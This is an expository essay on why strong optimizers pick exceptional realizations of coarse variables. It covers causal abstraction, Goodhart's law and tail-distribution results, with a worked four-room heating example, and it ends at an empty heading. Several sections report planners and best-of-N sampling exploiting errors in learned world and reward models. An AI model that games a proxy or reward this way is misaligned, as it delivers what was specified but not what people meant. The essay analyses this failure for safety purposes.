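# How strong optimization breaks coarse descriptions of the world

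## Coarse variables and the fine states beneath them

People describe the world, and state what they want from it, in summaries such as the temperature of a house, the health of a patient or the smile on a face in a photograph. An enormous number of different arrangements of matter can produce each one. The rules people use to reason about these summaries (a warm house has running water, a smiling person is probably content) do not depend on which arrangement is the actual one. This is usually harmless, but when a process searches hard for the easiest or highest-scoring way to produce a given summary, it may find an arrangement for which the rules are false.

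Most of the concepts needed to state this carefully come from two fields. Statistical mechanics derives the behavior of bulk matter from that of its molecules. The theory of causal abstraction, a younger field, gives exact conditions under which a simplified causal model agrees with a detailed one.

### A gas and its summary

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) starts with the example of a gas. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, too many to measure individually. Someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure would also have little use for a model of each molecule.

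A complete list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules is the *fine state* of the gas. Temperature, which tracks the molecules' average kinetic energy, and pressure, the force per unit area with which they strike the walls, are *coarse variables*. The function that takes each fine state to its coarse values is the *abstraction map*, usually written τ. It discards nearly everything, so a vast number of fine states share any one temperature and pressure, and each of them is a *realization* of those coarse values. (Much of the literature writes micro-state and macro-variable for fine state and coarse variable.)

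A *coarse model* is a set of laws that predict coarse variables from other coarse variables. The standard example for a gas is the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, where p is pressure, V is volume, N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. Someone who heats a sealed container can use this law to calculate the new pressure from the new temperature without knowing what any individual molecule is doing.

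The law does not hold for every realization. Suppose all the molecules happened to be in the left half of the container, with their speeds unchanged. N, V and T would be the same, so the law would predict the usual pressure on every wall, but for an instant no molecules would hit the right wall. This state is possible but extremely improbable. Even with a hundred molecules instead of 10²², the chance of finding all of them on the left is less than one in 10³⁰.

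That probability depends on a distribution over fine states. The *base distribution* gives the probabilities of fine states when nobody is optimizing, which for the gas means when nobody is steering molecules. An *exceptional realization* is a fine state that is rare under the base distribution and for which the coarse model predicts wrongly. Rarity alone is not enough, since any exact list of 10²² positions and velocities is rare, and the gas law holds for almost all of them.

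### When two levels agree

If someone heats the sealed container, we can find the resulting pressure in two ways. We can change every molecule's velocity as heating would, follow the collisions, and then summarize the final fine state by computing its temperature and pressure. Or we can summarize the initial fine state, raise the temperature in the coarse model, and calculate the pressure from the gas law. The coarse model is *consistent* with the fine one if intervening and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing and then intervening.

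Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as two routes that end at the same place. With F for the fine model and C for the coarse one, their condition is

τ(F(u, i)) = C(τ′(u), ω(i)), for every background condition u and every allowed intervention i.

F(u, i) is the fine state that results from intervention i under conditions u, which the model takes as given. The map τ′ translates those conditions into coarse terms, and the map ω translates the intervention, for example from "add so much speed to each of these molecules" to "raise the temperature by ten degrees". Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for probabilities. The distribution of the summary after the fine intervention must equal the coarse model's distribution after the translated intervention.

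Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher totals reduced disease, and others found that they increased it. The current consensus is that the total combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore produce the same total, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. The later review *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point using just a sum.

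In the setting of *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, two fine-grained interventions that produce the same total lead to different outcomes, but the coarse model makes only one prediction for that total.

The trials exposed the problem with total cholesterol because it is misleading even for ordinary diets. The temperature of a gas is misleading only for states that nobody encounters by accident. Variables like temperature are riskier under optimization, because people don't learn where they fail even from long experience.

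Averages can also pass the test exactly. Take n fine inputs and m fine outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that the mean of the inputs then predicts the mean of the outputs consistently, provided that every input has the same total weight a, summed over all the outputs. In Beckers and Halpern's restatement the coarse law is

mean output = (an/m) × mean input + noise.

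If every input has the same total weight, moving one unit from one input to another doesn't change the total output, so all sets of inputs with the same mean have the same effect. When the total weights differ, sets of inputs with the same mean can produce different outputs, and anyone who can choose between them can gain by doing so.

### Which interventions count

The consistency condition covers only *allowed* interventions. Both Rubenstein and colleagues and Beckers and Halpern include the set of allowed interventions in the definition of a causal model, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their exact results would fail if the set were larger. For instance, the theorem on averages allows setting all the inputs together or all the outputs together, but not setting one input on its own.

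Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond the same way to two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the three group totals and the winning side. It is consistent with the fine model as long as the campaign can influence voters only through the advertisements. If someone can also fix voter 3's vote, it is unclear which coarse intervention this corresponds to. A campaign that could buy individual votes would therefore be making interventions for which no one had checked the coarse model.

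The *valid region* of a coarse model is the set of fine states and interventions for which it predicts correctly. Shrinking the set of allowed interventions makes consistency easier to achieve, until in the limit consistency is worthless. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model gives one background condition probability 1, then each counts as an exact transformation of the other under the 2017 definition. They propose stricter definitions in response. The mildest requires consistency under every distribution over background conditions, so that a convenient choice of probabilities cannot make models that disagree count as consistent.

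A related mistake is to protect a coarse law by redefining which actions it covers whenever it fails. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that a causal model makes testable predictions only after someone has specified which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model. In the paper's opening dialogue, a researcher accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the data match her prediction. Under that rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment. A defender of any coarse law can do the same by saying after each failure that the action "was not really" heating the house or raising cholesterol. The law then no longer offers any guidance about what to let an optimizer do.

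### Why coarse laws usually hold

Coarse laws work despite their exceptions largely because of averaging. When a coarse variable is the mean of n independent contributions of similar size, the individual deviations largely cancel, and the typical deviation of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 10²² molecules, that factor is 10⁻¹¹. Pressure is steady because a deficit of fast molecules at one spot on the wall almost always offsets a surplus at another.

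The deviations cancel largely because the contributions are independent. If the contributions move together, their deviations add up, however large n is. A process that sets the contributions in a coordinated way destroys that independence.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, takes a more general argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. An experimenter working with bulk matter cannot control its microscopic details, so those details almost certainly differ between runs. If the experiment still gives the same result each time, they must be irrelevant to that result. Millidge adds, on what he calls an intuitive basis, that many random interacting processes converge on a few well-known distributions that can be described by a handful of parameters. This would explain why useful summaries are common.

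Jaynes's argument assumes that the details vary without anyone controlling them. Repeated experiments sample the base distribution, so their agreement is strong evidence about typical realizations, but very little evidence about a state chosen by someone who controls the details.

The same dependence appears when we reconstruct a fine state from a summary. Millidge uses the principle of maximum entropy, under which we assume the most spread-out distribution compatible with what we know. If we know only that a box contains gas, we assume that the molecules are spread evenly through it. If we also know the average energy, we get the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution of speeds. These are good guesses about an undisturbed box, but there is no reason to expect them to hold for a box in which someone has arranged the molecules for a purpose.

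### Average and worst-case error

Outside mathematics and computing, few coarse models satisfy the consistency condition exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) hold that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. They discuss a model of El Niño by Chalupka and colleagues, who compressed wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across a grid of the equatorial Pacific into two coarse variables. Chalupka and colleagues wanted a change in the coarse wind variable to have one definite effect, whichever pattern of winds realized it, and their model achieved this approximately.

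*Abstraction error* is the gap between what the coarse model predicts and what the fine system does. For background condition u and intervention i, d(u, i) is the distance between the two sides of the consistency condition. The *worst-case error* is the largest value of d(u, i) over all background conditions and allowed interventions. (Strictly, Beckers and colleagues first choose the translation of background conditions that minimizes this value.) A worst-case error of at most α is a strong guarantee, because the coarse prediction then stays within α of the truth whichever allowed intervention produces the coarse change.

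For many purposes this is too strict. People who set a room to 70°F, as Beckers and colleagues remark, do not have in mind the version that superheats one corner and freezes the rest so that the mean comes out right. They usually know something about the mechanism: the heater may have a fan, which makes a fairly even distribution of heat the likely one. The authors record such knowledge as a probability P(i | j), the chance that the fine intervention i is the one that carried out the coarse intervention j. The *average error* for j is then

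Σ P(u) · P(i | j) · d(u, i), summed over all u and i.

They score the whole model by the largest such average over the coarse interventions. They also define a measure for users who worry mainly about serious mistakes, which is the probability that the error reaches some threshold β.

A coarse model's worst-case error can be far larger than its average error. Suppose a model predicts that every room in a house is at the house's mean temperature, and its error for that house is the largest difference between any room's temperature and the mean. Suppose also that, among a million houses that each have a mean of 20 degrees, the error is 60 degrees for one house and 2 degrees for all the others. The worst-case error is then 60 degrees, but the average error is 2.000058 degrees, which is too close to 2 for anyone looking at the average alone to suspect the outlier.

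An optimizer, meaning any process that compares options and keeps the one with the best score, chooses its interventions instead of drawing them from P(i | j). A small average error for the fan heater therefore carries over to the optimizer's plan only if the plan resembles what the fan heater would have done. A small worst-case error over everything the optimizer can do would carry over without that condition, but interesting coarse variables seldom have one.

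Researchers have not agreed on whether to take the worst case over interventions or the expectation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) lists one earlier proposal that uses the worst case and two that use the expectation. The paper's own measure separated valid from invalid explanations in all ten test systems, and can converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions. This makes it useful for judging explanations of a system that nobody is optimizing. But a sample of 30 has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including a realization whose probability is one in a million, so this kind of sampling reveals almost nothing about rare exceptions.

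The error of a coarse description also depends on the question it is used to answer. Millidge defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries for answering a set of queries, and measures how much it "leaks" by comparing the true answers with those from the maximum-entropy reconstruction, averaged over the queries. The mean temperature of a house answers the query "what is the mean temperature?" with no leak, but people who ask for a mean of 20 degrees care about other queries, such as whether they can sleep in the bedroom and whether water comes out of the tap.

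### The four-room house

Suppose a house has four rooms, A, B, C and D. It is 0 degrees Celsius outside and in any unheated room. Heating costs 1 per degree in room A and 3 per degree in each of the others, perhaps because A is small and well insulated. The owner asks a planning program for a mean temperature of 20 degrees at the lowest cost.

The fine state is the list of the four rooms' temperatures, and the abstraction map takes their mean. In the owner's coarse model, a house with a mean of 20 degrees is comfortable and has working pipes. Under the base distribution, produced by ordinary heating systems and open doors, room temperatures differ by only a few degrees, so the model is reliable.

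If four rooms average 20 degrees, their temperatures add up to 80. Heating every room to 20 costs 20 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 200. If A is at a degrees and the other three share the remainder equally, the cost is a + 3 × (80 − a) = 240 − 2a. Each degree the program shifts into room A saves 2.

| Room A | Rooms B, C and D | Mean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 26 | 18 | 20 | 188 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 140 |
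| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The cheapest solution heats room A to 80 degrees and leaves the others at 0, for a cost of 80. The mean is 20 degrees, as the owner asked, but room A is hot enough to kill someone and the pipes in the other three rooms freeze.

A little optimization helps the owner. With A at 26 and the rest at 18, the house is still pleasant and the bill is 12 lower. But the saving per degree stays constant as A rises from 20 to 80. Nothing in the cost changes at the point where the house stops being habitable, so the program continues until the other rooms can get no colder.

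The cheapest plan also puts one room as far from the mean as the limits allow. When the mean is 20 and no room is below the outside temperature, the largest possible departure is 60 degrees, which occurs only when one room is at 80 and the other three are at 0. There are four such arrangements, one for each room that could be the hot one. The program was minimizing only cost, but it reached a worst case of the owner's coarse model because cost is a weighted sum of the temperatures. Under limits of this kind, a weighted sum takes its lowest value at a corner of the permitted set, and the corners here are those four arrangements.

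The program had something to exploit because the weights differed: heating cost more in some rooms than in others. If it had cost the same in every room, the bill would have met the condition from the theorem on averages, and every realization of the mean would have cost the same. Minimizing the bill would then not have favored the lethal one, but it would not have ruled it out either, because the objective still would not have included the owner's wish for running water.

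### The argument and its origins

The laws that connect coarse variables hold for typical realizations, and almost all the evidence for them comes from typical realizations. An optimizer that scores options by a coarse variable and something else, such as cost, chooses among realizations by criteria unrelated to how typical they are. If it is strong enough and has enough control over the fine state, it may therefore choose a realization for which the laws fail, and then the reasons for wanting the coarse variable to take that value no longer hold.

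The idea is older than the formal theory of causal abstraction. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this sentence in discussing how to build an agent to act on one's behalf, where optimization magnifies any error in the target. Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four kinds, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed his taxonomy further.

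In *Edge instantiation*, a page last edited in 2016 on the reference website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme of what people had in mind. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. In the four-room house, the unconstrained aspect is the spread between the rooms.

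Stuart Armstrong coined the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept from one model becomes ambiguous in a finer or wider one. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of a system, with a gas as his first example. He then asks which questions a given summary can reliably answer. One of his cases is a traffic map of New York that works well until a troll in the transport department starts consulting it and closing whichever roads will make it most inaccurate.

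## How optimization selects exceptional realizations

The conclusion that a strong optimizer may pick a realization for which the coarse laws fail depends on five premises:

1. Many fine states realize the coarse value that people ask for.
2. Some of these realizations are exceptional and lack the benefits that people expected from the coarse value.
3. The optimizer's score takes no account of how typical a realization is.
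4. Some exceptional realizations score higher than the best typical ones.
5. The optimizer can find one of these high-scoring exceptions and bring it about.

If all five hold, an optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring option it can find will end up with an exceptional realization.

### How the premises can fail

Premise 1 is almost always true, because a summary that discarded no detail would not be much of a summary.

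Premise 2 fails when the coarse model is exact, as it is for averages when every input has the same total weight. It also fails when the model is wrong but the error is welcome. Someone who has only owned electric radiators might believe that a house gains one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A heat pump delivers several units, which breaks that rule at no loss to the owner. Many good inventions are rare states that violate a coarse model, so the argument also needs the claim that the rare states lack the benefits.

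Premise 3 describes most scores by default, but people can make it false by adding a penalty for unusual states. Premise 5 depends on the kind of optimizer, because one that draws candidates at random finds an exception only by chance, while one that can construct a chosen state can produce an exception directly.

Premise 4 decides whether optimization makes any difference. Suppose that a fraction ε of states are exceptional under the base distribution, and that an optimizer keeps only the states that score above some threshold t. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a surviving state is exceptional are

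ε/(1 − ε) × P(score > t | exceptional) / P(score > t | typical).

If exceptional and typical states have the same distribution of scores, the last ratio is 1 for every t, and the share of exceptions stays at ε however severe the selection is. For example, someone who picks the reddest of a million boxes of gas is no more likely to get one with all the molecules in its left half than someone who picks at random. If exceptional states tend to score lower, selection reduces their share. Exceptions are therefore harmless unless something connects them with high scores, which can happen in three ways.

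### Savings on what the goal leaves out

In the four-room house, every arrangement with a mean of 20 degrees met the goal equally well, so cost determined which one was selected. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that shows how general this kind of pressure is. In the model, a state of the world consists of n features, each with a lowest possible value. Raising any feature uses up some of a limited budget. True value can depend on all n features, but the proxy includes only some of them.

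When the proxy is maximized, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An optimizer that measures only happiness pushes y to 0 and x to about 4.25, which is then also the total. This is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain for one that started at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

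Driving the unmentioned features to their minimum does not always do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which it would. Neth objects that their result guarantees harm only if the minimum values are low enough, and that their condition rules out every true utility function that has a lower bound. His alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. This condition is plausible for running water in a house, and it depends only on the order in which we would rank the states.

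The model assumes that heating room A does not warm the other rooms. If some of the heat passed through the walls, the planner would gain less by neglecting the other rooms. Side pressure is dangerous for features that compete with the goal for resources, but much less so for features that are by-products of pursuing it.

### Escape from a trade-off

An exceptional state can also score higher on the goal itself. Suppose an optimizer with limited fuel must maximize the pressure on a piston at one end of a sealed container. According to the gas law, tripling the pressure at a fixed volume requires tripling the temperature, which takes fuel. But the law assumes that the molecules move equally in all directions, while only their motion toward and away from the piston contributes to the pressure on it. If every molecule moved along that line with its kinetic energy unchanged, the pressure on the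 piston would be 3NkT/V, three times what the law predicts, and there would be no pressure on the side walls.

The exceptional state avoids the trade-off between pressure and fuel that the coarse law imposed. An engineer could therefore no longer rely on the fuel limit to keep the pressure within what the piston can withstand.

Optimizers tend to end up in exceptional states because the coarse law limits the combinations of pressure and fuel that typical states can achieve. Once an optimizer has reached one of the best of these combinations, any state that scores better must violate the law and is therefore exceptional. Such a state may not exist, because the conservation of energy also imposes trade-offs, which no arrangement of molecules can avoid.

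### Errors in the optimizer's own model

An optimizer that plans with the coarse model can itself be misled, whereas in the previous two cases it may understand the fine state perfectly. Robotics researchers often train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. As *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains, nothing keeps this search close to the behavior in the training data. It moves into states that are rare or absent in that data, where the model's errors are large. Even small errors accumulate, because the planner feeds each prediction into the next.

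The resulting plan resembles an adversarial example, an input optimized until a classifier mislabels it with high confidence. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) analyzes failed plans in this way and cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which the total reward a plan actually earned fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted total stayed high. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes such exploitation as a value inversion, in which the model ranks the worse of two options higher. A model that overestimates every plan by the same amount is inaccurate, but the planner can't exploit it because it still ranks the plans correctly.

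*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that try many random variations of a plan and score them with a reward function learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect reward function, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task except one, so the learned reward functions caused most of the decline. On a drawer task, the estimated return rose sharply as the true return fell. The paper interprets this as the planner finding states that the reward function overrates.

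Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict how well the scorers ranked the planner's own proposals. A scorer trained on 500 labels for the drawer task reached 0.88 accuracy on held-out examples, but its ranking of the proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. The scorer for the hopper task showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on the labeled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

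Overrated states explain only part of the loss. Random changes usually make a good plan worse. In these tests they lowered the true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with the learned scorers recovered only part of that. The exception was the window task, where search helped because the changes lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0.

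Other experiments found little or no exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients with planners that sample. All overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. The paper attributes this overestimation to how the value function was fitted, and it found no evidence that its combined planner exploited the model more than sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributes the small gaps to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which lets the planner observe the real state again before its errors can build up. That explanation would not apply to a plan that someone has to carry out in full before learning whether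 it worked.

When an optimizer exploits errors in its own model, it gets less than it predicted. (A milder shortfall, the optimizer's curse, occurs even with unbiased estimates, because the option with the highest estimate is usually one that was overestimated by chance.) A more accurate model would solve the problem and also serve the optimizer's own objective. In the house and piston examples, by contrast, the optimizer gets exactly what people specified, though not what they meant. A more accurate model would help it find the exceptional state sooner, and comparing predicted and actual scores would reveal no error.

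### One state in a million

A small example shows how much selection it takes to pick out an exceptional state. Suppose the scores of typical states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each typical state's true value equals its score. One state in a million is exceptional, with a score of 6 but a true value of 0. An optimizer draws n states at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

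The winner is exceptional if the n draws include at least one exceptional state and no typical state that scores above 6. The probability of drawing at least one exceptional state is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. A typical state scores above 6 only about once in a billion draws, so we can ignore that possibility for n up to a few million.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is exceptional | Average true value of the winner |
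|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 37% | 3.9 |

The average value is higher with 100,000 candidates than with 100, but the gains shrink as candidates are added, and the value peaks somewhere below 100,000. With ten million candidates, the optimizer does hardly better than picking a state at random.

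The recovery in the last row happens because typical states in this example can reach any score, given enough candidates, while exceptional states never score more than 6. With a billion candidates, the best typical state scores above 6 more often than not. If the exceptional states scored 60, or if typical states could not score above 5, no feasible number of candidates would produce a recovery.

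To be chosen, an exceptional state has to outscore the best typical candidate, not just the average one. If exceptional states scored 2 in this example, the chance of choosing one would never exceed about 1 in 60,000, because a few dozen draws usually produce a typical state that scores more. But the best typical score grows slowly with the number of draws, n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates a classical result that the average maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n). An exceptional state that scores 6 therefore stays above the average best typical score until n is at least e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

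In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of selection, a regulator instead sets a threshold and permits every state whose proxy score reaches it. The following table shows this rule applied to a billion states from the same example, 1,000 of which are exceptional.

| Threshold | Typical states above it | Exceptional states above it | Exceptional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350,000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
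| 4 | 31,700 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 287 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 5.5 | 19 | 1,000 | 98% |

Of the states that score above 4, 97% are as good as their scores, but half of those that score above about 4.75 are worthless. An inspector who knew only the first figure might reasonably decide to raise the threshold.

### A bound on how much selection is safe

When an optimizer samples from the base distribution, a simple bound limits the danger whatever the scores are. The chosen state can be exceptional only if at least one of the n candidates is. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. Since each candidate is exceptional with probability ε,

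P(the chosen state is exceptional) ≤ nε.

For 10,000 candidates and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1%, close to the exact figure of 0.995% in the example. The bound holds even if the candidates are not independent or someone designed the score to reward exceptional states. At a million candidates, the bound reaches 100%, so it excludes nothing.

Choosing the best of n candidates applies log₂ n bits of selection, and each additional bit doubles the bound. Exceptions with probability ε can dominate only after about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 20 bits when ε is one in a million. Finding 100 gas molecules all in the left half of a container takes 100 bits. Finding all 10²² molecules in a litre there takes 10²² bits, so no one will ever find such a state by sampling.

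The same limit matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses to a prompt and a second model, the reward model, selects the one it scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the worst-case harm from this method by constructing a case much like the example above. The harm comes from responses that the language model rarely generates and the reward model scores inaccurately, which appear among the candidates once N is fairly large.

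Using the union bound requires knowing ε, which is hard to measure when it is small. To keep the risk for 10,000 candidates at 1%, ε must be at most one in a million. A tester who draws states at random needs about 3 million draws without an exception to establish that with 95% confidence. In general, certifying a risk of δ for n candidates takes about 3n/δ such draws, so the tester has to examine far more states than the optimizer does.

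### Light and heavy tails

In the example, every error had the same size. Real scores have errors of many sizes, so the effect of strong selection depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works this out for a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V.

Here, a distribution has a *light tail* if large values become rare faster than exponentially. The normal distribution has a light tail. For example, fewer than 1% of standard normal values above 4 are also above 5. Each further increase of one unit is less likely than the one before, so a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, states with a score of 6 have an average true value of 3. On average, half of the score is error, but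 the true value still rises with the score.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially, for example if the density falls like exp(−√x). Each further unit then lowers the probability by a smaller factor than the one before. As a result, when independent values from such a distribution add up to a very high total, one of them usually contributes almost all of it. With the density above, the combination of 100 and 0 is about 60 times as likely as that of 50 and 50.

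If the error has the heavier tail, the part that supplies the high total is nearly always the error. The authors prove that if X has a heavy tail (strictly, if it is *subexponential*) and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

States selected for an extremely high score are on average worth no more than states picked at random. Mild selection still helps, but the gain disappears as selection becomes stricter. Conversely, if the tail of X is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected states provably increases without limit.

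El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that even limiting the KL divergence from the base distribution does not guarantee a good outcome when errors are heavy-tailed.

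The light-tail result gives little reassurance about coarse models. A model whose errors are tiny on average but occasionally enormous can still have a light tail in the technical sense, because its errors are bounded. The one-in-a-million example has a light tail for this reason, and it eventually recovers, as the converse describes. But it recovers only after the optimizer has passed through the range where the large errors dominate, and in practice the optimizer may never get that far.

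The assumption of independence is a more serious limitation. If V and X are independent, selection can't make the expected outcome worse than a random draw. For any given error, a high total score requires V to be above some level, which can only raise V's average. The theorem therefore covers optimization that achieves nothing, but not the kind that does damage, as in the four-room house, where the shift of heat that lowered the bill also froze the pipes.

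The essay acknowledges that independence fails in real life. It predicts that more complicated or more heavily optimized plans will tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, though some very good plans may be easier to check, as formal proofs are. One of its exercises is to find a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but selection still gives worse results than random choice.

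In one example, the true value V is positive or negative with equal probability, and its size follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. When V is positive, the score equals V. When V is negative, the score is V plus or minus V² − V, depending on a coin flip, so a state worth −5 can score 25. States that score at least 1 have an average true value of 0.67, but the average falls to −1.3 for states that score at least 4 and to −6 for states that score at least 25. About one state in 600 scores at least 25, so such states are easy to find.

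The result for light tails can also fail when the error depends on the true value. Let the true value V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every state had a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, independent of V, the average true value of the selected states would increase without limit as the selection threshold rose. But here only mediocre states have errors, so the highest scores go to mediocre states with large positive errors. The average true value of the selected states therefore never gets far above 1, and it approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

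### Sampling and constructing

The calculations so far assume that the optimizer draws states from the base distribution and chooses among them. The planner in the four-room house instead calculated the cheapest arrangement directly, so it could find that arrangement no matter how rarely ordinary heating produces it.

Random sampling at a billion samples per second would take about 40 trillion years to find just 100 gas molecules all in the left half of a container. An experimenter can put all 10²² molecules of the gas there by pushing a piston halfway across. At room temperature, a slow push takes about 29 joules of work, roughly enough to lift three kilograms by a meter. If the experimenter then pulls the piston away very quickly, the gas is briefly in a state that sampling would never have found. Physicists similarly use radio pulses in spin-echo experiments to steer atomic nuclei into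 arrangements that would practically never arise by chance.

*Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which produce many candidates and compare them, from controllers, which follow a single path and steer it using feedback. The guidance system of a heat-seeking missile is a controller that gets this feedback from its sensors. Where the missile ends up is a small target only compared with all the places it might have gone. The union bound requires a count of candidates, which here is 1, so the missile would seem to be hardly optimizing.

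Gradient search repeatedly changes a state in the direction that raises its score fastest. It lies somewhere between sampling states and building one to order. A participant in the online discussion *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* estimates from the success of image classifiers, which have millions of parameters, that gradient descent can apply between thousands and trillions of bits of optimization. Even the low end of that range is far above the 20 bits at which one-in-a-million exceptions become a problem.

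Another participant reports an experiment on whether gradient search also does worse than sampling at the same score. The experimenters used a small neural network as the true value function and trained a second network to imitate it from 50 points. They drew a million random points and moved a copy of each uphill on the second network's score for 50 steps. Among points with the same score, the moved copies had lower true values than the original random points.

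The result reversed when the experimenters trained the imitation to match the slopes of the true function instead of its values. Gradient search therefore does not necessarily do worse than sampling, and much depends on whether the proxy is accurate about the directions the search moves in. Other participants disagreed about which method finds more exceptions. If errors form narrow peaks with broad bases, a local search will climb many peaks that random draws would miss. But local search can also miss exceptions. One participant compared it to water running downhill across the United States, which is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower.

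A version of the union bound still holds for optimizers that generate their own candidates, but ε is then the fraction of exceptions among the states the optimizer proposes, which can be far larger than the fraction under the base distribution. *Back on Track* (2026) limits this fraction in a robot planner by centering the proposed actions on what the robot's existing policy would do. According to the paper, this reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of errors in the world model.

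An optimizer that can construct states is limited by how hard they are to build and how precise its control is. A thermostat that can only switch a central furnace on and off cannot concentrate the heat in room A, however long it searches, while a program that controls a separate valve for each room can do it after one calculation.

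## How this failure relates to Goodhart's law and edge instantiation

Goodhart's law covers several failures, and only some of them involve exceptional realizations. Manheim and Garrabrant define a *Goodhart effect* as a case in which optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G(s), which assigns a value to each state s of the world, but can act only on a metric M(s). The regulator selects states with a high M or intervenes to raise M.

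### Four Goodhart effects

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric is the goal plus a random error, states with a high metric also tend to have a high error. Someone who takes one thermometer reading in each of a hundred houses and buys the house with the highest reading will probably get a fairly warm house with a thermometer that reads too high. This happens without any law about houses failing, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

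*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the relationship near the ground and used it to find the windiest height could pick one where that relationship fails.

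In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A company that builds many windmills on a windy site slows the wind there, so its earlier wind measurements no longer predict how much power it will get.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. An agent can also exploit noise in the metric. Suppose a buyer ranks houses by thermometer readings, and an estate agent who knows each reading's error wants to sell houses with high commissions. The estate agent shows only houses where the commission and the error are both above average or both below it. The buyer then picks a house with a high reading, which tends to have a high error and therefore a high commission.

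### Where broken abstractions fit

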